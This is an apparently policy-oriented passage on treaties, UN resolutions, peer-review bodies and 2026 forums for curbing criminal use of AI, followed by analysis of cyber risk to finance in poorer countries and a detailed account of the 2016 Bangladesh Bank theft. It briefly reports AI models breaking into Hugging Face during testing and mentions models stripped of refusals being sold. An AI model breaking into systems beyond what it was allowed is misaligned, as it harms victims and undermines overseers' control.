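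They do give some reason to begin with crimes that hurt both countries. AI-enabled fraud, which Xiao also lists as a subject for cooperation, already has victims in both. The police could start with a named gang and account, and each government would have its own reason to finish the case.

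## What can treaties and wider groups of countries add?

Police who have already identified a gang and an account can often use existing cybercrime treaties. These treaties don't mention AI, but they usually still cover crimes committed with it, because they define crimes by what an offender does to somebody else's computer or money. They are much less help in deciding who may sell or publish a powerful model.

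### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Countries outside the Council can also join. About 80 countries now belong to the convention, including the United States, Japan and Brazil, but not China, Russia or India.

Each member must make it a crime to break into a computer system, intercept private data, damage data, disrupt a system or commit fraud by computer. Its police must be able to order a company to preserve records it might otherwise delete. Each member must also run a 24-hour contact point for other members.

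Suppose an extortionist in Brazil uses a model hosted in the United States to attack a French hospital through a server rented in Japan. French investigators call the Japanese contact point, and Japan orders the server company to keep its logs for at least 60 days while France prepares a formal request for them. France also asks the United States to preserve the model provider's records. It has to ask quickly because providers may soon delete them. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps Fable conversations for only 30 days. If the records identify a suspect, France can ask Brazil to extradite him. Brazil does not extradite people who were born Brazilian, but the treaty would then require it to put the case before its own prosecutors if France asked.

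If the extortionist lived in Russia, France could not use the convention to obtain evidence there or to have him arrested.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime, which is intended to apply worldwide. Its list of offences is similar, with additions such as grooming children online and spreading intimate images without consent. It also provides for sharing electronic evidence and a 24-hour contact network, as CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* describes.

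The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December but only three ratifications. Signing only shows an intention to join, and most countries then need a vote in parliament. When 72 states signed in October 2025, Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, thought it should not take long to reach 40 ratifications.

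China, Russia and North Korea have signed the UN cybercrime treaty. The United States has not, so no cybercrime treaty binds both it and China, although the two countries have had a general agreement on legal assistance since 2000. India, which stayed out of the Budapest Convention, signed the UN treaty on 25 September 2026.

The first three members of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* have already narrowed what they accepted, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Azerbaijan will treat damaging data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Vietnam will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. All three refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. Differences in what counts as a crime matter because a country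 will usually extradite someone only for conduct that is a crime in both places.

### Do the treaties cover crimes committed with AI?

Cybercrime treaties cover most crimes committed with AI. A person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank commits the same offence as someone who types the commands. The bank's logs and the model provider's records are both electronic evidence.

Supplying the tool is a harder case. Both treaties prohibit selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes, if the supplier intends someone to commit them. This would cover the British seller of ransomware kits, but not the developer of a general-purpose model, even one that was very good at hacking. Someone who removed a model's refusals and sold it on a criminal forum might be liable. ARTEX's developer would have a reasonable defence, since both treaties exempt tools meant for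 authorised testing.

The offences also require intent. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them, but this was probably not a crime under either treaty unless a person intended it. The treaties help to catch attackers after a crime but do little to stop them from getting a model, since neither requires developers to check customers, keep records in case police want them later, or test a model before publishing its weights.

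### The human rights objections

Propp recalls that Russia originally pushed for the UN treaty and that its first drafts alarmed civil society groups and large technology companies. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that the request also covered "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". The final text dropped these and instead covers crimes such as hacking and fraud.

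Critics still object to the rules on evidence. Members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involved a computer. Some governments punish criticism that severely, so they could ask another country for a dissident's messages or, by the same reasoning, his conversations with a chatbot.

The treaty lets a state refuse a request if it has good grounds to think the aim is to punish someone for political opinions. The treaty also forbids its use to suppress human rights. But the state that receives the request decides whether to refuse, so two authoritarian governments could help each other. The Budapest Convention's evidence rules are at least as broad. It differs mainly in its membership, and many of its members are subject to the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights.

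Security researchers have a separate worry about being prosecuted, because they sometimes enter systems without permission to find flaws. The UN treaty lets states limit the offence of unauthorised access to people who break through security with dishonest intent, but doesn't require them to. Azerbaijan chose that limit.

Governments have also failed to agree on the role of outside groups in monitoring the treaty. Talks in January 2026 on rules for the members' conference broke down over this issue, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026) in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* One disputed proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. If it were adopted, a rights group could attend the conference but might not be able to describe how a specific government had abused the treaty.

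In January 2027 the UN will discuss whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol. A protocol could in principle create offences specific to AI, such as selling a model altered for crime. Propp sees the meeting as another chance for Russia to try to control information. That risk seems larger than the benefit, because existing offences cover most AI-assisted crime and a new negotiation could revive the proposals that governments rejected the first time.

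### Can AI borrow from nuclear non-proliferation?

Criminal law mostly applies after somebody has acted or tried to, while nuclear non-proliferation aims to keep the weapon out of reach. In his reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng says the non-proliferation system depended on three things. Strict controls on critical materials and technologies made a bomb hard to acquire. International obligations made each government responsible for regulating the companies, institutions and people on its territory. And the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists with few places to operate.

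Zheng argues that this experience cannot be applied directly to AI, which has no scarce ingredient like uranium for governments to control. Counter-terrorism also relies on tracking materials, money and chains of command, and a few people with rented servers may leave little of these to track.

His objections are strongest against the first pillar. Part of the second can still work, because a government can regulate a developer or a cloud company even if it can't count copies of a model. The third is the easiest to copy but probably the least useful on its own, since some of the governments that condemn ransomware attacks on hospitals also shelter the gangs.

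Zheng would concentrate on the most catastrophic uses rather than ban the spread of the technology in general. He would have Washington and Beijing agree on red lines first, then take them to regional and global forums. He would also have existing AI bodies at the UN explicitly address the risks from non-state actors, clarify what states must do to prevent misuse, and connect this work to counter-terrorism.

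### Resolution 1540

A legal model for the second pillar already exists. In April 2004, soon after a Pakistani scientist's private network for selling nuclear technology was exposed, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It binds every UN member, including those that never signed the relevant weapons treaties. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw attempts to obtain these weapons, as well as assisting or financing such attempts, and control materials that could be used to make them.

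The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That definition would help classify the contractor who spies for a government and also robs companies, since only the spying could have lawful authority. The resolution already applies to anyone who tries to make a biological weapon with a model's help, but it does not clearly apply to the model itself. The "related materials" that states must control include technology only if it is covered by certain treaties and arrangements or is on national control lists.

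No government has formally proposed the text of an AI version, but the duties in Resolution 1540 suggest what it might contain.

| Duty under Resolution 1540 | Possible duty for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons | Give criminal groups no access to models for attacks | Some governments shelter such groups |
| Outlaw attempts to make or obtain the weapons | Outlaw knowingly supplying a model for serious attacks | Proving what the supplier knew |
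| Account for and secure materials | Make developers protect weights, and make providers check customers and keep records | Many weights are already public |
| Control borders and exports | Require tests and permission before a dangerous model's weights leave the country | A download passes no customs post |
| Report to a UN committee | Report on AI laws and how the state enforces them | A good law may have no effect |

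A country with no AI developer would still have duties. If it had one large data centre, it might have to make the operator identify anyone renting enough processors to run a leading open-weight model, keep the rental records for a year, and answer requests from foreign police. These rules seem feasible for one company but would be much harder to apply to every small firm that rents out a single server, which is enough to run smaller models.

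States would also have to agree on which models to control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) suggests starting with models trained using 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations or more, if tests also show abilities well beyond earlier models. Regulators could check the amount of computing fairly easily, but better training methods would soon let developers build equally dangerous models with less of it. The abilities condition would stay useful for longer, but many governments have nobody who can run the tests.

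Resolution 1540 is weakly enforced. Nearly every country has reported to the committee that oversees it, but the committee relies heavily on what governments tell it and cannot punish them. A similar resolution on AI would probably produce many new laws within a few years but little evidence of whether they worked.

The Security Council has only 15 members, so it can legislate for the world much faster than a treaty conference. Some countries resent this. Pakistan voted for the 2004 resolution as a Council member, but objected to the Council taking on such a role. Its 2026 warning against using safety measures to deny countries technology suggests that it would object again. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a resolution. They could accept the 2004 one partly because it did not restrict their own arsenals, and an AI resolution would have to avoid restricting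 their AI programmes too.

### Peer review and blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts pressure on governments without a treaty. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, set it up in 1989. It now has 40 members, including the United States and China, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards through the main body or a regional one.

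Specialists from other countries review each member. They read its laws, then visit to check whether they work, for example by looking at prosecutions and confiscated money. A country with serious failings usually gets time to correct them. After that, the Task Force may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The worst cases go on a separate blacklist, which has included North Korea and Iran.

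Grey-listing hurts a country because banks elsewhere become more cautious about customers from there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The United Arab Emirates spent about two years on the list and tightened its controls to get off it.

An AI task force could review whether a country's providers detect stolen accounts, whether its police answer requests in time, and whether its developers test models before publishing the weights. Reviewers could try to open accounts with false documents, and they would learn more from this than from reading a company's policy. Such reviews would fill the main gap in Resolution 1540.

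The penalty is harder to copy because a bank can see that a payment comes from a listed country, while an attacker can connect through a server somewhere else. Cloud companies could check customers from listed countries more closely, but this would mostly inconvenience honest customers. Websites that host models could refuse new releases from developers in those countries, which might persuade a company that wants many users.

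Reviews also tend to be hardest on weaker countries. The Task Force decides by consensus, and it has never grey-listed the United States, even though its 2016 review found serious gaps in American rules on disclosing who owns companies. An AI list that named small countries with poor police forces but left out the two countries that develop nearly all the leading models would target the wrong countries. Some governments have also used the money-laundering standards as a pretext for restricting charities, as the Task Force has acknowledged. Rules on keeping AI from "extremists" could easily be misused in the same way.

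### What the forums of 2026 did about misuse

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcomes of the repeated meetings on AI that leaders and officials held in the summer of 2026.

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, leaders met the heads of AI companies and adopted nine declarations. The commitment that came closest to addressing criminals was to coordinate measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents. In May, officials had updated the G7 framework under which companies report on their own safety practices, but the leaders' texts did not mention it. Tanner and colleagues' account of the summit includes no commitment to keep models from hackers or terrorists.

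The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and invited all 193 member states. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which could include criminal use but didn't require anyone to discuss it. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A treaty on denying access to frontier AI would therefore start with little support from many of the governments that would have to ratify it.

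The UN's new scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report at the same meeting. The report covered security, among other subjects, and pointed to gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The report could give governments a common set of facts, but others have to turn those facts into duties.

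China used its AI conference in Shanghai later that month to promote a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it (Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, presumably excluding China). An accompanying Chinese action plan listed security governance among eight areas of work. Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and described the organisation as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Many Chinese developers' models are open-weight, so an organisation centred on Beijing could influence their release, but so far its purpose seems to be spreading access to AI.

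The most practical work on misuse happens in a smaller group. In November 2024, the United States, eight other countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025, its members jointly tested AI agents for risks including fraud and hacking. They can compare methods without a treaty and learn whether a safeguard that works in English also works in other languages. China was not a founding member and has since set up its own counterpart, so although the network's testers can examine Chinese open-weight models, they have no regular way to discuss the results with Chinese regulators.

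GCSP identifies four dangers that worry governments everywhere: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that escapes control. It recommends a common definition of a serious incident, which would include theft of model weights and harmful AI-run cyberattacks, and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. New York already has a similar deadline, and California requires developers to report critical incidents. A common definition would be useful for the US-China incident channel, which doesn't have one.

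But the evidence for this agreement is uneven. GCSP counts companies' safety frameworks, non-binding guidance and an American draft bill alongside laws. It also counts the protocol that Bessent announced in May, which the two governments had not negotiated. Governments may well share these fears but not be ready to accept the same restrictions.

### The San Francisco Declaration is about supply chains

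Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026): Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. On 15 November 2026, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that nine governments, not including Singapore, had agreed to protect AI technologies. The declaration is about securing AI supply chains, though that description could suggest an agreement to keep AI from criminals.

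The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the minerals, chips, energy and factories that AI depends on. Its signatories plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security. They also promised to protect AI technologies whose illegal transfer could give other states a military or intelligence advantage, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing the *Financial Times*. That promise is mainly about rival governments, chiefly China, although the text does not name China.

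*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) mentions "misuse" as well as unauthorised transfer. Better protection against foreign spies would also make it harder for a gang to steal a model's weights. The declaration offers nothing more than this against criminals, and it does not address stolen accounts, resellers or open-weight releases.

### A small club or the whole world?

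Small groups of countries act faster than large ones. The UN cybercrime treaty took about five years to negotiate and draft, and has gained three members in the two years since its adoption. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications to take effect and did so in under three years. Pax Silica grew from the seven countries that signed its original declaration in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank, but it is a less fair comparison because the declaration is non-binding and a government can sign it without changing any law.

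| Arrangement | United States | China | What it offers against criminals' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Member | Outside | Evidence and extradition after a crime |
| UN cybercrime treaty | Has not signed | Signed | The same, once it is in force |
| Resolution 1540 | Bound | Bound | Duties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only |
| Financial Action Task Force | Member | Member | A method of review, and rules on laundered money |
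| AI institutes' network | Founding member | Outside | Shared testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder | No clear commitment |
| San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Outside | Some protection against theft |

Clubs do worse on coverage. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Any group without China therefore leaves out the only large producer of frontier models besides the United States, and the companies that made many of the models attackers used in autumn 2026. A group of only the United States and China would cover most of the developers but few of the places where gangs live and rent servers.

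Washington and Beijing disagree about where such rules should come from. Three days after Xi left the United States, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The White House does not want even its dialogue with China to move towards global governance, and it sent an adviser to Geneva to speak about adoption and growth. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the November signatories an "exclusive small circle".

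China is less consistent than this suggests, because it is also building an organisation with 28 partners. Each government prefers the groups in which it has most influence. At the UN, China can expect sympathy from countries that want access to AI and resent American export controls. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, thinks Washington is using AI talks to put other nations at a permanent disadvantage. Many governments that use Chinese open-weight models might find that persuasive, particularly after the United States cut off foreign users of Fable in June.

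A government that had no part in writing a rule may see it as less legitimate, and may sign it but give the police no money to enforce it. A gang needs only one such country to operate from. The Financial Action Task Force overcame this problem by using access to the banking system as an incentive. An AI club could similarly give vetted defenders in member countries early access to restricted models if their governments met common standards. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories already want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. The offer would mean less to countries content with free Chinese models, so it would work much better if China took part.

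A sensible order would be close to Zheng's. The United States and China would first accept a narrow standard, then a wider group would review how well its members apply the standard, and a binding UN text would follow only once there is something worth making universal. Meanwhile, the UN could provide evidence and a place for poorer countries to object. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial without US-China cooperation on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The Global Dialogue's current mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

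## How could weak defences in poorer countries threaten global finance?

Poorer countries have little influence over the rules for frontier AI, but rich countries may have selfish reasons to care about poorer countries' defences. In May 2026, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system and lends to countries in trouble, warned in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* that attackers might target regions with weaker defences. They said that helping emerging and developing economies was critical to global stability. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had warned in April that the financial system was not ready for AI-driven attacks, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026).

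The strongest version of the argument is that an attacker needs only one way into the financial system, and AI makes even small banks worth attacking. These banks can send trusted payment orders to New York or London, and they run much of the same software as the largest banks. If attackers broke into many of them at once, customers and other banks might lose trust in payments generally, including payments from banks that nobody had attacked.

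An attack on a poorer country would threaten global finance if it caused a systemic event, meaning one that disrupts the financial system as a whole. A theft is not systemic if only the victim loses money, however large the sum. Most of the evidence on poorer countries shows that attackers can hurt them. Much less evidence addresses whether the damage would spread beyond them.

### What the IMF and the FSB measured

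In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of 13 October 2026, the IMF named cyberattacks as one of three growing risks, along with a fall in the price of AI-related assets and a sharp rise in government bond yields. The report's analytical chapters cover hedge funds and the tokenisation of financial assets, not cyber risk.

In more than 70 per cent of reported cases in 2026, software providers had almost no time to repair a flaw before attackers exploited it, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). In 2021, the share was less than half that, and providers typically had close to 300 days.

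*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF staff note from June (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), explains a measure of this kind. The measure counts the days between the public announcement of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that exploits it. If the attack came on or before the day of the announcement, the flaw counts as a zero-day. The measure leaves out flaws that nobody exploited and those whose exploitation nobody noticed. If the October figure rests on similar data, it does not mean that attackers immediately exploit 70 per cent of all flaws.

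The figure also doesn't compare countries. When attackers exploit a flaw before a repair exists, a bank in Frankfurt is as unprotected as one in Dhaka. Installing repairs late matters for the other flaws, and it also leaves a bank exposed for longer once a repair is available.

Adrian and colleagues write that emerging and developing economies use the same digital infrastructure as rich ones but often have smaller security budgets, weaker supervision and less access to the best defensive AI. They add that banks there buy more custom-made programs from small suppliers, who may be slow to issue fixes. These claims are plausible, but they rest mostly on reasoning, and the discussion of the divide gives no figures for them. Adrian and colleagues also concede that AI is less effective against custom-made systems. Their grouping includes China and Brazil, so it is much wider than lower-income economies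 (those the World Bank classifies as low-income or lower-middle-income).

Vamvakidis and Wu's own comments on emerging and developing economies are about finances. Recent shocks have reduced these countries' reserves, which would make any new shock harder to absorb. According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, the IMF thought that none of the three risks would necessarily threaten stability by itself, but that existing weaknesses could amplify them. In the IMF's stress test, banks with 22 per cent of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. The test modelled general financial stress, not a cyberattack, but an attack would presumably do more damage if banks were already weak.

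Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, he warned that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. This could undermine confidence across the market, he wrote, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he urged firms to make sure they can restore important systems from "bare metal", or empty machines. The FSB (2026) also wants governments to support the safe release of models worldwide, so its chair sees restrictions on access as part of protecting banks.

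In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, Martin (2026) took the quoted phrase to mean the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. The FSB (2026) seems to have meant only the most immediate concern about frontier AI. In the same press release, it warns at length about debt, private credit and overpriced shares. The release does not estimate the likelihood or cost of a systemic cyberattack, or discuss lower-income economies.

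The World Bank's 2024 report *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* estimated that a developing country could raise its output per person by about 1.5 per cent if it went from having many major cyber incidents to having few. That is a good reason for such a country to invest in security, but it is not evidence that weak defences there threaten the financial system elsewhere.

### How trouble could spread

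Banks send each other payment orders through messaging networks. The best known is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that connects more than 11,000 institutions. SWIFT carries the orders but does not hold the money.

Banks make international payments through correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another bank abroad. A bank in Dhaka that often pays in dollars keeps some in an account at its correspondent, a bank in New York. To pay an American supplier, it sends the correspondent an order over SWIFT. The correspondent can check that the order came from the Dhaka bank's system with the right credentials, but it cannot tell who typed it. An intruder who controls that system can therefore send orders that look genuine, and the correspondent will probably pay them unless the payments themselves look suspicious.

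The bank whose account the thief emptied loses the money first. Other banks suffer if that bank can no longer pay what it owes them, or if correspondent banks start to doubt genuine payment orders. Suppose thieves sent false orders from 20 central banks in one weekend. The correspondents might decide to confirm every order from dozens of countries by telephone. The delay could harm the financial system more than the theft, because payments to honest companies would arrive days late and some of those companies would then miss payments of their own.

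Shared technology is a separate channel, and Adrian and colleagues consider it the main one. If thousands of banks use the same operating system or database, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack many of them before they install a fix. If they all rely on one cloud company, the attacker may need to break into only that company. KARTE, the Japanese service that attackers broke into in November 2026, was a supplier of this kind, though it did not mainly serve banks.

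Weak defences in poorer countries could threaten global finance in two ways. Attackers might practise a new technique on a bank that has nobody watching its network, then use it on better-defended banks elsewhere. They might also get into an international company through an office in a poorer country. Many Western banks and software companies have large offices in India, a lower-middle-income country, although security there may be as good as at headquarters. There is little public evidence that attackers have used either method to disrupt global finance.

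Urgent security warnings are especially hard for a bank with few engineers to act on. On 22 October 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reported that security agencies wanted organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline. A bank that cannot update the same day must either leave its systems exposed or stop its own services.

An interruption can also start a bank run, in which many customers withdraw money at the same time because they fear the bank will run out. Banks lend out most of what people deposit, so a run can cause even a sound bank to fail. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in deposits and $150 million in cash and assets it can sell immediately. Ransomware shuts down its app for three days, and a rumour spreads that savings have disappeared. If customers try to withdraw a fifth of the deposits when the app returns, the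 bank needs $200 million and is $50 million short. It has to borrow the rest or sell loans quickly at low prices. Such a sale can also reduce the value of similar loans at other banks.

*The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) describes the same progression, from an operational failure at an important institution to a wider loss of confidence. So far the evidence for cyber-related runs is weak. IMF officials have found some signs of them at smaller banks, according to Central Banking's *IMF officials warn cyber risks are growing*, but those banks were American and the withdrawals were modest. A run in a small country would be most likely to spread abroad if the bank had foreign owners, or if investors withdrew money from other countries they thought had the same weakness.

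Finally, a country could lose trade finance, the short-term credit and guarantees that let an exporter ship goods before the buyer pays. With a letter of credit, for example, the importer's bank promises to pay once the exporter presents the shipping documents. If the exporter doesn't trust that bank, a larger international bank may also promise to pay.

Suppose hackers take over several banks in a small country, and foreign correspondent banks suspend those banks' accounts while they investigate. The larger banks also stop guaranteeing the local banks' payments, so exporters ask for cash in advance. Importers cannot send it, because their banks cannot use the dollars in the suspended accounts. After a few weeks the country may run short of fuel and medicine, even if the hackers stole very little.

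Correspondent banks have left poorer countries before, partly because checking customers there for money laundering costs more than the business earns. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Adrian and colleagues worry that AI-enabled attacks could similarly split the global financial system. Losing its correspondent banks would be a disaster for a country, but rich countries would hardly notice unless it happened to many countries at once.

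### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The most famous attack of this kind took place in February 2016, before criminals had AI agents. Thieves sent orders to move $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. American prosecutors later charged hackers who worked for North Korea.

The hackers started more than a year earlier by emailing the bank's staff, pretending to be a job applicant. At least one employee opened the applicant's file, which let the hackers into the bank's network. They spent months moving from one computer to another until they reached the ones that sent SWIFT messages. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall, a filter that blocks unwanted connections, and that it used second-hand network switches costing $10 each. The weak point was in Dhaka, as nobody had broken into SWIFT's own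 network or the New York Fed's computers.

In May 2015, accomplices opened accounts under false names at a branch of the Philippine bank RCBC, put $500 in each, and left them unused. The hackers then waited for a weekend when days off in Bangladesh, the United States and the Philippines would slow everyone down. On Thursday, 4 February, after most of the staff in Dhaka had gone home and while it was morning in New York, they logged in with stolen credentials and sent 35 orders. Bangladesh's weekend began on Friday and America's on Saturday, and Monday was the Lunar New Year holiday in Manila.

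The New York Fed rejected the first 35 orders because they lacked the names of the banks that should pass the money on. The hackers corrected the orders and resent them the same day. This time the Fed paid five, worth $101 million. It held the other 30 partly by luck, according to Reuters. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a ship and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match led the Fed's staff to look at the orders more closely.

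| Orders | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed held them |
| 1, to Sri Lanka | $20 million | A bank along the way questioned a misspelling, and the money came back |
| 4, to the Philippines | $81 million | The money reached RCBC, and the thieves withdrew nearly all of it |
| Total: 35 | $951 million | |

The Sri Lankan payment was for a charity, but the hackers misspelled "foundation" in its name as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing on the money, asked Bangladesh Bank about it.

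The hackers had also installed software that deleted traces of their orders and stopped a printer from printing the usual records. Staff noticed the broken printer on Friday but did not see New York's questions about the payments until Saturday, and nobody at the New York Fed answered them that day. The staff's request to stop the payments reached Manila during the holiday. RCBC had the message on Tuesday, but the branch still let the thieves withdraw about $58 million that day. Much of the money went through casinos, which the Philippines' anti-money-laundering law did not yet cover. Bangladesh got back about $15 million that year.

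The checks stopped about 91 per cent of the money, though not in the way they were designed to. The New York Fed had paid five orders that were unusual for Bangladesh Bank, which normally sent fewer than two per working day. Reuters found that none of the bank's orders in the previous eight months had been to an individual. These departures from past behaviour would have been a better reason than a ship's name to stop the orders.

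A hacker with a language model would probably have spelled "foundation" correctly and might have got the format right the first time. With only the spelling corrected, the thieves would probably have taken $101 million instead of $81 million, and the match with "Jupiter" would still have held up the other $850 million. AI would have helped more with the preparation. The hackers took a year to get from the first email to the payment orders, while the FBI found that some ARTEX users had gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. A thief who can work that fast can attack several banks before the first one warns the others.

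The theft did not threaten global finance. Bangladesh had about $28 billion in foreign reserves, so even the full $951 million would have been only about 3 per cent of them. The central bank's governor resigned, but the country kept paying its debts. Thieves had tried the same method on commercial banks in Ecuador and Vietnam in 2015, and there too the damage did not spread beyond the victims and their correspondent banks.

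### How large is the gap in defences?

The most detailed figures on supervision come from an IMF survey, published in March 2023, of how financial authorities in 51 emerging and developing economies dealt with cyber risk.

| What was missing | Share of countries or authorities |
|---|---|
| A specialised cyber-risk unit within the supervisor | 68% |
| Rules or guidance on testing cyber defences | 64% |
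| A national cyber strategy for the financial sector | 56% |
| A dedicated system for reporting incidents | 54% |
| Cybercrime regulations | 48% |
| Dedicated rules on cybersecurity or technology risk | 42% |

The largest gap is in specialist staff. A supervisor without a specialist unit may have people who can judge a bank's loans but nobody who can judge whether an intruder could reach its payment system. If the first two rows cover the same countries, at least 32 per cent had neither specialists nor rules on testing. In those countries, bank managers could easily believe their defences were adequate because nobody had tested them.

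The situation had not changed much a year later. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* reports that about half the countries surveyed had a cyber strategy for finance or dedicated regulations. Neither set of figures includes a matching result for rich countries, so they show that many supervisors lack basic tools but not how much further ahead rich countries are. The standard is also rising. *Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision*, which the IMF published in January 2026, calls for frameworks that cover all of a bank's technology, and Adrian and colleagues add that good practice includes systematic testing and oversight of suppliers. A country with no specialist unit can copy such rules into law quickly, but it will have nobody to enforce them.

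International indices of cyber laws need careful interpretation. One that the IMF used for its 2024 research scores countries from 0 to 10, combining laws on cybercrime, privacy and electronic transactions with broadband connections, the use of digital payments, spending on research, and threats from foreign governments. A poor country could pass excellent laws and still get a low score because few of its people have broadband. Georgieva's finding that rich countries are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income ones also does not show how well countries protect that infrastructure. A country with few digital services gives attackers fewer targets. Poorer countries may be most vulnerable while they are moving their payments online and have not yet hired people to defend those systems.

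Poor reporting makes all of this harder to measure. *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector* (Khiaonarong and Shanyuan, 2026) found that cyber-enabled fraud had nearly tripled, and that even this figure was too low because many victims do not report fraud and some countries publish little data. Industry studies cited in the paper suggest that scams cost developing economies a larger share of output, although each victim in a rich country tends to lose more. A country with few reported attacks may have good defences, few attackers or no system for counting attacks.

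The claim that banks in poorer countries leave more security holes unpatched most needs data on patching speed. Researchers could measure how many days these banks' internet-facing systems take to install an important update, and compare them with banks elsewhere. The IMF's figures on zero-days measure how fast attackers move, so they don't show how fast banks patch. Adrian and colleagues may well be right that banks in poorer countries are slower, but the difference could be two days or two months. If attackers can write a working exploit within hours of an update, even a two-day delay would be dangerous, and many banks in rich countries would be exposed too.

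Access to defensive AI is uneven too. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, suggests that the costs of attack and defence may favour attackers. It also suggests that the effect on systemic risk will depend on who has the best tools and enough computing power to run them. A bank in Nairobi that cannot get Mythos could use an open-weight model such as Kimi to search its own code for flaws, but it would need engineers who can fix them.

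### Is the greater danger in the financial hubs?

Lower-income economies produce less than a tenth of the world's output, and India accounts for about half of that. Low-income countries produce less than 1 per cent. A loss that would ruin a bank in one of them is tiny relative to the global financial system. Fedwire, the payment service that the US Federal Reserve runs for banks, moves more than $4 trillion on an average day. The $951 million that the thieves tried to take from Bangladesh Bank is about 0.02 per cent of that.

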